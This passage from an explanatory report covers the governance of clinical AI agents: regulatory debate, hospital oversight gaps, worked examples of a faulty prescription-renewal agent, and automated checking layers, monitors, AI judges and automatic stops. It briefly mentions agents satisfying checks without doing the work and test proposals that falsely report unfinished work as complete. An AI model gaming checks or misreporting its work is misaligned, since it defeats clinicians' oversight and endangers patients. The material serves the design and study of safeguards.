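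The paper asks whether agents need extra evaluation because they take several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review. It also asks how manufacturers should detect changes to a model that another company supplies, and whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

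The value of that trade would depend on how often the manufacturer monitors the system. A manufacturer could call either monthly sampling or daily review "postmarket monitoring", although daily review detects a fault much sooner.

None of this has changed the rules. The FDA says the paper is not guidance, even in draft, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Lawyers in Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* believe the approach would almost certainly need new statutes. The agency says it aims to issue formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It has received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

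### What hospitals do after launch

Testing before launch is common but inconsistent. UPMC's Center for Connected Medicine and KLAS interviewed 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Of those whose organisations had deployed other companies' AI tools, 92% reported evaluating them, according to TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*. But only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated test environment. Some used "validation" to mean checking that a workflow functioned, while others meant assessing accuracy, bias and drift over time.

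There is much less evidence of oversight after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. The title overstates this result, because a team may have a mechanism but not mention it in a paper about accuracy. Even if every team had reported fully and the 12 were a random sample, up to 22% of deployments could still have such a mechanism (one-sided 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/12)). A second review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), also found limited direct evidence of live monitoring.

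Inova Health, a Virginia health system, illustrates the problem of volume. It has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. It used to collect vendors' information in Word documents and track its inventory in spreadsheets. At 12 new features a month, it would have 214 in a year. If a committee spent half an hour on each new feature and half an hour a year on each existing one, its work would grow from about nine hours a month to 15.

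Inova now uses a central platform that it is helping Signal 1 develop. Staff at first chose measures separately for each tool. They now start with standard sets that cover about 95% of what a tool usually needs, according to Inova's chief data and AI officer. This saves work, but TechTarget gives no figures on whether it reveals faults sooner.

Mount Sinai in New York, which is testing the same platform, uses AI in more than 100 ways. A separate assurance lab evaluates the riskier tools before launch and monitors them afterwards, so at least one large hospital has a formal mechanism for overseeing them.

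Staff may not know what their hospital's policy requires. In March 2026, Ipsos polled 355 US physicians and nurses for Wolters Kluwer Health, a publisher that sells clinical software. According to TechTarget's *Survey*, 27% said their organisation had a published policy on generative AI. Of those, 22% (about 6% of everyone polled) knew of a policy that divided responsibilities between clinicians and AI tools. Some of the others may work under policies they have never seen, but such a policy is unlikely to help them when an agent goes wrong.

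The Imprivata survey from the first section, in which 72% of respondents reported unapproved agents, warrants more caution. *Healthcare's agentic AI boom is outpacing governance* (Hughes, 2026) reports an Imprivata executive's warning that agents without guardrails could endanger patients, and the company's access-management business benefits when hospitals worry about that risk.

### Approvals that describe an earlier version

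A committee may approve the renewal agent in January, but the agent's model, patients or data can change afterward. *Healthcare AI Governance Needs Post-Launch Control* observes that the original assessment stays the same. DeepSeek made ten documented releases under one model name in 19 months, or about six a year, so an annual approval of an agent that used that name could be six releases out of date by December.

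*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating each update as a formal change, with criteria set in advance, documented approval and the ability to suspend the system or return to the old version. This works for updates the vendor announces, but after a silent update nobody knows to start the procedure. The clinics can partly solve this by writing into the approval that a changed result on the nightly test cases counts as an update, whatever the version number.

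The blank kidney results are harder for a governance document to cover. The model, the prompt and the vendor's software still match the approval, and only the laboratory's file format has changed. If the committee reviews the agent once a year and nobody monitors it in between, a fault that starts at a random time lasts six months on average and causes about 730 extra wrong renewals. An approval that lists each laboratory the agent depends on, and gives one person the job of asking about format changes, might have prevented the fault.

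### Reviewers without time to review

Suppose the approval names the clinics' medical director as the person who oversees the agent. At two minutes each, reading all 200 daily requests would take her six hours and 40 minutes. If she has only one hour a week, she can read 30. The cumulative-sum chart needs about 300 reviewed cases to detect the fault, so detection would take ten weeks, and the agent would make 280 extra wrong renewals in that time. If she instead spent 40 minutes every working day reading a random sample of 20, detection would take three weeks. The usual delay of 15 days applies only if somebody also reads the sample at weekends.

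*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls such oversight nominal and argues that it is insufficient if clinicians lack the time or ability to find errors. The clinics can avoid this by writing the review hours into the approval and naming a deputy for holidays. They should also state how many requests a day the approval covers. If the agent came to handle 2,000 requests a day, reviewing a 10% sample would take six hours and 40 minutes, and the medical director's 40 minutes would cover only 1% of them.

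Clinicians expect this extra work. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany, who expected less routine administration but more supervision. One of the study's themes is that automation redistributes work rather than removing it. The participants volunteered and mostly described what they expected from agents, so the study can't show how large the extra workload would be.

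### Limits without numbers

Many policies include a promise to act if performance deteriorates "materially". Even the careful list in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* includes material changes in calibration, unacceptable differences between groups and substantial changes in software behaviour. A hospital still has to set numerical thresholds for these. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists which measures should trigger action among the open research questions.

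Suppose clinicians review 300 requests and find nine errors when they expected three. Without a written limit, committee members may disagree about whether this is a fault or bad luck. If they wait another month for more data, the agent makes 120 more wrong renewals.

A numerical limit can also be too far from normal performance to detect the change that the clinics care about. The faulty agent is still right in 97% of cases, so it would pass every review under a policy that requires at least 95%.

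A better rule would read: "Clinicians review 20 random requests a day. If the chart reaches 4, the pharmacist on duty suspends the agent that day." This rule saves the four days people would otherwise spend deciding, which prevents 16 wrong renewals. The record of daily reviews also helps afterwards. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026) points out that an institution that switches off an unmonitored tool rarely knows how long the tool had been performing below its accepted level or how many people that affected.

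### Rules that never reach the software

The clinics' policy might state that nobody may renew this blood-pressure drug without a kidney result from the past 12 months. This rule names a drug, a test and a period, so it's clear enough for any pharmacist to follow. But the agent still sends the fault's four extra renewals a day, all of which break the rule, because the policy is a file on the clinics' intranet and the agent's software still treats a blank result as normal.

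A governance document cannot block a prescription renewal that breaks its rules, however well the rules are worded. Someone has to turn each rule into a check that runs before every renewal, such as a machine-readable policy. Otherwise, reviewers can only find violations after the agent has sent the prescriptions.

Permissions are an easier way to connect a document to what the software does. *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026) describes software for incoming referrals and separates where it helps somebody interpret information from where it may change something. If the approval allows the renewal agent to read blood results and send renewals but not to edit records, IT staff can give its account exactly those rights. The agent then can't edit a record even if its instructions change. Permissions wouldn't stop the blank-result fault, though, because the agent is allowed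 to renew prescriptions and is choosing the wrong ones to renew.

### What documents do well

Software can raise an alarm, but someone still needs the authority to switch off a service that patients and staff rely on. If only a weekly committee has that authority, the agent keeps running until the next meeting. A pharmacist who notices the problem on a Saturday may also hesitate to act because she could face complaints if she is wrong. A written rule that lets her suspend the agent, and protects her if the alarm was false, costs almost nothing and takes effect immediately.

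Writing the limits before launch also makes them harder to relax later. The vendor earns money while the agent runs and the clinics save staff time, so both have a reason to explain away nine errors. That's harder once they have agreed in writing that this many errors should stop the agent.

Documents also create liability. If a contract requires the vendor to report a known fault within one day, the clinics can claim damages when the vendor takes 29 days, as long as OpenAI took to tell the Australian government about the Medicare break-in. The threat of a claim may get the vendor to report sooner even if nobody sues. Fear of lawsuits can also make the documents vaguer, because it gives a hospital a reason to promise only "appropriate monitoring".

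US law is still unclear about who pays when clinical AI harms a patient. The American Medical Association argued in an October 2026 brief that this could leave physicians with the blame even when they couldn't adequately oversee or override the system, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). A draft Senate bill, the PATIENT AI Act, would have officials hold a public meeting on how to divide liability among clinicians, hospitals, insurers, developers and others, and would set up a pilot to improve the monitoring of software devices after launch. Neither the meeting nor the pilot would settle a claim against the renewal agent's vendor, so for now the contract matters a lot.

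### Should clinicians be the safeguard?

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* sets out why W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks current governance relies too much on individual clinicians. Federal rules assume that a clinician will judge each recommendation, and hospitals without enough specialist staff also rely on their clinicians for oversight. Those clinicians often lack the time and training to evaluate the software, and they are prone to automation bias.

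In the short term, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians narrow, clearly defined tasks, with training and support. In the long term, he wants regulators to test AI systems with minimal clinician oversight and approve those that work safely under that condition, with experts checking random samples after launch. He believes this could expand access to care in places with few specialists, where requiring a clinician to check everything can leave patients with no service at all.

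The medical profession argues for keeping clinicians involved partly because they may have information the software lacks. The American College of Physicians and Utah's medical board objected to unreviewed renewals because each renewal requires a fresh judgement about the patient. A doctor may know that a patient has been losing weight or has started to forget her pills, even if neither is in the record. The profession's other argument is about responsibility. The German clinicians in the study by Mache and colleagues spoke of delegating an action to software without delegating the responsibility for it, and a professional who remains responsible will reasonably want the chance to reject the action.

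The AMA's complaint about liability is consistent with both positions. It is unfair to blame physicians for errors they had no real chance to stop, and the remedy could be to give them more control or to stop treating them as the safeguard.

Even inattentive clinicians can be more useful than Price's argument might suggest if they review every request and somebody counts their rejections, though this takes a lot of their time. Suppose reviewers catch only one wrong renewal in three, about the same rate as in the inbox experiment. If they read every request before the agent acts, they stop only two of the faulty agent's six daily errors. But if somebody also tracks their rejections on a chart, the fault can be detected in about six days, during which about 16 extra wrong renewals reach patients. If the same reviewers read only 20 requests a day after the agent has acted, detection takes about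 35 days and about 140 extra wrong renewals get through. Both charts allow one false alarm about every 13 months.

Full review takes six hours and 40 minutes a day, compared with 40 minutes for the sample. The clinics can manage this for the first few weeks of a new agent or after a major update. At 2,000 requests a day, full review would need nine or ten clinicians doing nothing else, and the clinics would have little reason to use an agent. Price's random checks are the realistic choice at that volume, but they are too slow to be the only protection, particularly if reviewers miss most of the errors they read.

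## Automated checks and stops before an action takes effect

At 2,000 requests a day, clinicians can't read every renewal before it goes out, but software can check each one in a fraction of a second. In the usual design, the agent can only propose an action. A separate layer checks the proposal, then allows it, holds it until missing information arrives, refers it to a clinician or refuses it. Only this layer can send anything to the pharmacy, so the agent can't bypass the check.

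### One renewal request, step by step

When the 71-year-old woman's kidney result arrived blank, the agent treated the blank as normal and renewed her blood-pressure drug because no checking layer was in place. With a checking layer, the agent submits a structured proposal that lists the patient, the drug, the dose, the number of tablets and the kidney result it relied on.

The layer first confirms that the patient's drug is on the permitted list, which excludes controlled drugs. It then looks up her kidney result directly instead of relying on the agent's statement that the result is fine. The rule requires a plausible number from the past 12 months, but the field is blank, so the layer holds the request and asks the laboratory to resend the result. If a normal result comes back, the renewal goes out. If the result is abnormal, or none arrives by the end of the day, the layer sends the request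 to a clinician with the reason attached.

This rule prevents all four of the fault's extra wrong renewals from the first day, before any monitor has raised an alarm. It also adds few holds on a normal day, when the agent refers 56 requests and the layer holds the two with blank results, so 58 don't go straight out. During the fault, the agent refers 52 and the layer holds six. The total is still 58, so it doesn't reveal the fault, but the number of holds has tripled. The clinics should count the holds every day, because somebody still has to find out what happened at the laboratory.

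### Fixed rules in ClinGuard

A detailed design of this kind comes from Duke University. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe a layer for coordination work such as finding a patient a place in a nursing facility. A language model drafts the proposal, and fixed rules check it at five gates:

1. Does the agent have permission to do this for this patient?
2. Does every claim point to a source in the record?
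3. Does the action meet the hospital's and the insurer's rules?
4. Is the proposal complete and consistent?
5. How risky is it, and which person has to sign?

The check stops at the first gate the proposal fails. The layer then sends the proposal back for repair, or blocks it and passes it to a named person. People write the rules and give each one a version number. The layer doesn't learn from the agent's proposals, so they can't gradually make it more lenient.

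Some rules require turning a clinical judgement into numbers. In ClinGuard's example, a patient's circulation counts as unstable if average blood pressure stays below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes, if the patient is on a drug that raises blood pressure, or if the latest lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation) is at least 4 mmol/L. If the blood pressure and drug data are missing, the rule returns "unknown" and a senior doctor gets the case, whereas the renewal agent treated missing data as reassuring.

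To test the layer, the team took 200 proposals based on synthetic patients and 100 based on real hospital records, and damaged each in five ways: removing a required document, inventing a policy number, skipping a checkpoint, using outdated patient data, and reporting unfinished work as complete. A catch counted only if the right check reacted to the damaged version and not to the original. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of the damaged synthetic proposals and 87.4% of those from real records. The checks added about a tenth of a second to transactions that took around 25 seconds.

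The missing-document fault lowered the average. ClinGuard caught 56.5% of these faults in the synthetic set, because every original already lacked a required form and had set off the check. No proposal in the test reached approval, because the records lacked forms, insurance details and contact details that the rules required. The test therefore provides a good deal of evidence about blocking and very little about how often sound requests would get through. The five faults also came from the layer's own rules instead of real incidents, which made them easier to catch.

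Wu and colleagues say they claim no clinical benefit, safety gain or reduction in workload. They plan a trial at Duke in which hospital units switch to the system at random times. Three of them have applied for a patent on the design.

### Thresholds on a Policy Card

Rules like these need a format that software can read. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a file that travels with the agent and lists what it may do, what it must refer and what it must never do. One example covers software that suggests how urgently a patient needs care:

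| Proposed action | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest an urgency level | Vital signs present, risk below 0.6, confidence at least 0.8, no red flag | Allow |
| Suggest an urgency level | Red flag, confidence below 0.8, any vital sign missing, or chest pain at age 65 or over | Refer |
| Issue a diagnosis or prescription | Always | Refuse |

The printed rules overlap for some patients and miss others. A 70-year-old with chest pain, full vital signs, a risk of 0.5, a confidence of 0.9 and no red flag fits both of the first two rows, while a 40-year-old with a risk of 0.7 and nothing else unusual fits neither. The paper prints only some of the card's rules, so somebody has to check whether the others cover these patients.

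*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a design with a fixed order of precedence, in which a refusal overrides a referral and a referral overrides permission. An action goes to a person if it matches no rule or lacks required evidence. On 60,000 invented cases, this design never allowed an action that it should have stopped. The paper also compares several systems with two people's judgements on 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulations. The fixed-rule systems were more cautious than the people, and a language model came closer to the people's answers. Excess caution takes up clinicians' time with needless referrals.

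Mavračić's card also sets targets that half of the referred patients reach a clinician within 15 minutes and that clinicians later judge 90% of referrals warranted. Doctronic's software would miss the second target, as physicians found only 69% of its referrals appropriate. But an agent could reach 90% by referring only the most obvious cases, because the target doesn't count patients it should have referred but didn't. The clinics would need to review a sample of unreferred cases to find those patients.

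### Which written rules can run before an action

Many of the promises in a hospital's policies can't become checks of this kind. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, gives four conditions for enforcing a rule at the time of action:

- The software can observe what the rule depends on before the action happens.
- The rule is definite enough to give one answer.
- The work can tolerate the interruption.
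- Review afterwards would come too late.

The rule about kidney results meets all four conditions. A ban on renewing the drug for pregnant patients fails the first if the record doesn't show a new pregnancy, though the agent can fix that by asking. "Renewals must be clinically appropriate" fails the second. Phoning every patient before every renewal would fail the third. A check for misspelt names in messages would fail the fourth because a clerk can correct them later.

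Koch would leave requirements that fail these conditions to system design, human review or later audit. In his example, a purchasing agent can check that a supplier is on an approved list, but no rule can determine whether the agent ranked the suppliers fairly. The method sorts requirements, and nobody has yet tested whether organisations that use it place their checks better.

### A second opinion from five models

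Fixed rules can't check whether software has read a brain scan correctly, but other models can at least provide a second reading. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built at Stanford for software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Five submodels of different designs, trained to do the same task, each give a yes or no, and the monitor counts how many agree with the main product. Hospitals can use it on commercial software because it doesn't need access to the software's internals.

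They tested it on 2,919 scans with an FDA-cleared product:

| Submodels' agreement with the product | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 1,479 | 138 |
| Partial agreement | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 8.5% of the scans where all five submodels agreed with it, and on 35% of the rest. This difference can help a radiologist decide which scans to check most closely. Disagreement was most common when the bleeding was slight or something else, such as a calcium deposit, looked like blood.

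The monitor flagged a positive finding for closer reading if at most two of the five submodels agreed, and a negative finding only if none did. The accuracy gains depended on how common bleeding was, and they assume that the radiologist corrects every flagged error. For positive findings, accuracy would have risen by 4.7% in relative terms where 30% of patients had a bleed and by 38% where 5% did, with false alarms below 1% in both cases. For negative findings, the gain was 3.4% with 1.1% false alarms at 30% prevalence, but only 0.41% with 1.4% false alarms at 5% prevalence, where the alarms would mostly waste time.

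A hospital would also need many labelled scans to build its own version. The benefit of more training data levelled off at about 10,000 studies. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief by members of the same team, suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring after launch. It also notes that poor images and faulty input data can cause errors, so uncertainty is only one thing to monitor.

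The Stanford monitor advises a radiologist who reads the scan anyway. A department with software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own could use the same idea to release a report only if all the submodels agree. Errors like the missed bleeds among those 138 scans would then matter much more, because no radiologist would see them.

### AI judges that can block an action

For a text or a conversation, the second model is usually an AI judge, the kind of grading model that the cumulative-sum proposal was meant to track. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that a judge is a measuring instrument if it only scores outputs, but becomes part of the intervention when it blocks them or decides which cases clinicians see. If the judge blocks a patient's renewal, the patient goes without it, just as if a doctor had refused. The judge therefore needs its own clinical testing and regular audits.

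Across eight designs, AI judges were good at noticing false statements added to a clinical note but barely better than chance at noticing when a fact had been removed. In a test on children's care, judges that had to answer pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no human expert check the judges. Many of these results come from preprints, so the exact figures may change.

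Suppose a patient tells the renewal agent that she feels dizzy when she stands up, and the agent leaves this out of its summary. A judge that reads only the summary can't detect the omission. It should read the full conversation and compare each of the patient's statements with the summary, since that comparison partly restored the judges' ability to spot omissions.

Overall agreement with clinicians is a poor test of such a judge. On a normal day, 142 of the agent's 144 renewals are correct, so a judge that passed everything would agree with clinicians 98.6% of the time. The clinics need to know what share of wrong renewals the judge blocks. If it blocks 80% of them and 5% of the correct ones, the faulty agent's six daily errors fall to about one a day, and about seven patients a day wait for a clinician unnecessarily. To check these rates, clinicians should read random samples of both passed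 and blocked renewals without knowing the judge's verdict.

### Referral when confidence is low

The agent can also give a confidence score with each proposal, and the layer can refer any proposal below a threshold to a clinician. The threshold should be based on cases with known answers. Suppose clinicians have judged 1,440 proposed renewals from ten days and found 20 wrong. The clinics want at most 0.5% of the renewals sent without clinician review to be wrong.

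| Refer if confidence is below | Extra referrals | Renewals sent | Wrong among those sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60 | 1,380 | 12 (0.87%) |
| 0.90 | 140 | 1,300 | 6 (0.46%) |
| 0.97 | 340 | 1,100 | 1 (0.09%) |

A threshold of 0.90 meets the target with the fewest referrals, but the clinics picked it because it did well on these cases, and part of that may be luck. The clinics should now keep this threshold fixed and test it on new cases. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, they can accept at most two wrong renewals among 1,300 sent. If the true rate is 0.46%, they would expect six, and the threshold would pass only about one time in 16. The stricter threshold of 0.97 would pass nearly nine times in ten, but it would add 34 referrals a day, which would take 68 minutes of a clinician's time. If the clinics instead kept trying thresholds on the new cases until one passed,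 the result would again depend partly on luck.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns this procedure into a general test. For each agent, it finds the referral policy that reaches a target with the least human review, then tests that policy, unchanged, on held-out cases. The study covered 16 agent systems and 750 questions about past patients' records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. The most likely reason is that Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

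Those review shares are surprisingly high, because a perfect reviewer who corrected a random 13% of Sonnet 5's cases would raise it to 76% on average. Part of the extra review is probably needed for statistical certainty, and the method may also allow for reviewer errors. In any case, a target of 76% would be far too low for prescribing.

A confidence threshold won't stop an error that the agent fails to detect. The agent treats a blank kidney result as normal, so it would renew the woman's prescription with high confidence. The clinics also have to retest the threshold after an update to the agent, because a stated confidence of 0.97 may then correspond to a different error rate.

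### What sets off an automatic stop

The checks so far deal with one request at a time. An automatic stop responds to a pattern by suspending the agent or reducing its permissions without waiting for a meeting. ClinGuard is designed to react within seconds to triggers from single transactions, such as a failed delivery or a cluster of blocked proposals. It assesses triggers that need a group of cases, such as a gap between patient groups or a change in the inputs, over a seven-day window by default.

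One of its triggers is an approval rate of 100%, which may mean that the agent has found a way to satisfy the checks without doing the work, or that the checks have stopped running.

ClinGuard's permissions go down in steps. At Level 2 the agent acts alone, at Level 1 a person approves each action, and at Level 0 the agent only drafts. Level 2 is open only to low-risk administrative tasks, so by ClinGuard's standards the renewal agent should never have been sending prescriptions without a person reading them first.

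Level 1 may not be enough when a fault is suspected, because the doctors in the inbox experiment missed about two-thirds of the errors. Level 0 is safer because clinicians decide each request before they see what the agent would have done. The clinics could also move only the patients at risk to Level 0. For example, if the count of blank results jumps at one laboratory, only that laboratory's patients need to move.

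Software can lower an agent's permissions, but a person should restore them. Otherwise an agent with an intermittent fault would regain its permissions after each day the fault didn't appear. The medical director might restore them once staff have found the cause and the corrected agent has passed the stored test cases, then keep the agent at Level 1 for the next 250 renewals, as Utah does with new pilots.

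Patients still need their medicine while requests wait, and stopping some heart and blood-pressure drugs suddenly is dangerous. The clinics should sort the waiting requests by how many tablets each patient has left. Pharmacists can give emergency supplies where the law allows. The clinics need the same plan for a failure of the checking layer, because ClinGuard authorises nothing when it can't verify its rules or write its log.

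### A same-day stop on the referral rate

In the earlier referral-rate example, a fault cut the agent's referrals from 28% of requests to 20% and added four wrong renewals a day. An alarm set at 40 or fewer referrals in a day went off after two days on average. Suppose this alarm now stops the agent the same evening.

| Response | Average lag | Extra wrong renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the evening of the alarm | 2 days | 8 |
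| Alarm, then five days to decide and stop | 7 days | 28 |
| Cumulative-sum chart on reviewed errors, then the same five days | 20 days | 80 |

The same-day stop also means that most of the eight wrong prescriptions are still at the pharmacy when the agent stops, because patients collect their medicine about two days after the renewal. If staff have kept the agent's earlier version, they can rerun the two days' requests on it to narrow the search to about 32 renewals, then cancel the wrong ones that patients haven't collected. However, the fault has about a 6% chance of going unnoticed for more than four days.

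Even if the agent had no fault, the alarm would go off about once every five months. Each false stop would send 144 renewals to clinicians for at least a day, and handling them would take four hours and 48 minutes. False stops would therefore add about 12 hours of work a year and make about 350 patients wait longer than usual. If the agent has one real fault of this kind a year, the alarm would prevent 20 wrong renewals. That seems worth the extra work and delays, as long as no patient runs out of tablets.

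A stricter limit of 32 referrals would almost never cause a false stop, but it would take about 11 days to catch the same fault, and people would usually have decided by then.

At 2,000 requests a day, a false stop would create 48 hours of work a day, which no ordinary clinic could handle. But the higher volume makes the referral rate much steadier. A stop set at 24% would catch the fault on the first day nearly every time and give a false stop less than once in 50 years. Planned changes are then the main cause of needless stops, so the vendor has to announce them and the clinics have to adjust the limit beforehand.

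### Errors that the agent and the checker share

Two models trained on similar data tend to make mistakes on the same cases. The Stanford product was wrong on 592 scans. If each of the five submodels had made independent mistakes on a fifth of all scans, all five would have made the same error as the product about once in 3,000 times, so probably on none of the 592. They did so on 138, nearly a quarter. Adding language-model judges has the same problem. In the children's care study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, the judges agreed with each other more than with the physicians, and a panel did no better than the best single judge.

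The best remedy is to give the checker different information, which matters more than giving it a different model. An agent and a judge that both read the blank result can both treat it as normal, but a checker that queries the laboratory directly gets the real number. ClinGuard instead tests each proposal against a frozen copy of the data the agent saw. Auditors can then reproduce every decision, but an error in that copy affects both the agent and the check.

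### A checker that changes

A judge usually runs on a hosted model, so an unannounced update can change it as easily as it can change the agent. Even small changes to a judge can greatly affect its results. In one audit of note-taking software, rewording only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

The clinics can catch a large change in the judge quickly by testing it every night on the same 100 renewals known to be wrong. If it normally blocks 80 and one night blocks 40, the judge has changed. Clinicians would need months to learn this from a daily sample of 20 passed renewals, which would contain a missed error only about once in 17 days. They should still read that sample, because fixed cases can't show how the judge handles new kinds of patients. Before anyone switches off a faulty judge, they should make sure another check is ready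 to replace it.

Fixed rules go out of date as medicine changes. If a new guideline requires a kidney test every six months, the layer will keep accepting results that are 11 months old until somebody edits the rule. Wu and colleagues say that each rule needs an owner, a review date and eventually a decision to retire it, and that hospitals have to pay for this work. A careless edit is just as risky. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend running stored cases through the new rules before release and listing each decision that would change. An editor who meant to tighten one rule can then see, for example, that the new version also lets through ten requests the old one held.

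### Wrong decisions that break no rule

Suppose the woman's kidney result was normal ten months ago, but she has been vomiting for a week. The renewal satisfies every rule, but it may now be dangerous. ClinGuard can confirm that a proposal is complete and permitted, but Wu and colleagues don't intend it to give clinical advice.

The clinics can measure this gap by testing the rules on their own past errors. If the rules would have stopped 60 of the last 100 wrong renewals, about 0.8 of the usual two a day would still get through, and the remaining checks would have to catch them. Some of these errors show that the agent needs to ask another question, such as whether the patient has been ill recently. The agent can then ask it, and a rule can require an answer.

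Tightening the existing rules is usually a worse solution. If patients have one kidney test a year, spread evenly over the months, lowering the maximum age of a test from 12 months to three would hold three-quarters of renewals, or 108 a day, though nearly all of those patients would be fine.

### More referrals than clinicians can handle

Each check adds requests to the same queue for clinicians. The agent refers 56 requests a day, the rule on kidney results holds two, the confidence threshold of 0.97 adds 34 and the judge blocks about nine. If they all flag different patients, clinicians have about 101 requests to decide each day. There are only enough staff to review 85, so the queue grows by about 16 a day, and after ten days about 160 patients are waiting. Tired reviewers may then approve requests without reading them properly, which would undo the benefit of referring them.

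Wu and colleagues accept that rules that leave too many situations uncovered can overload staff in this way. The clinics should therefore set the thresholds together so that the reviews fit within the available hours. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.90 would cut the queue to 81 a day, which is within capacity, but about six times as many wrong renewals would get past that check. If the clinics can't accept that, they have to hire more reviewers or let the agent take fewer requests. The agent could stop accepting requests whenever the wait exceeds a day and tell patients to contact their clinic. Loosening the checks when the queue gets long would be easier, but it would let the riskiest renewals through on the days when staff have the least time to notice them.
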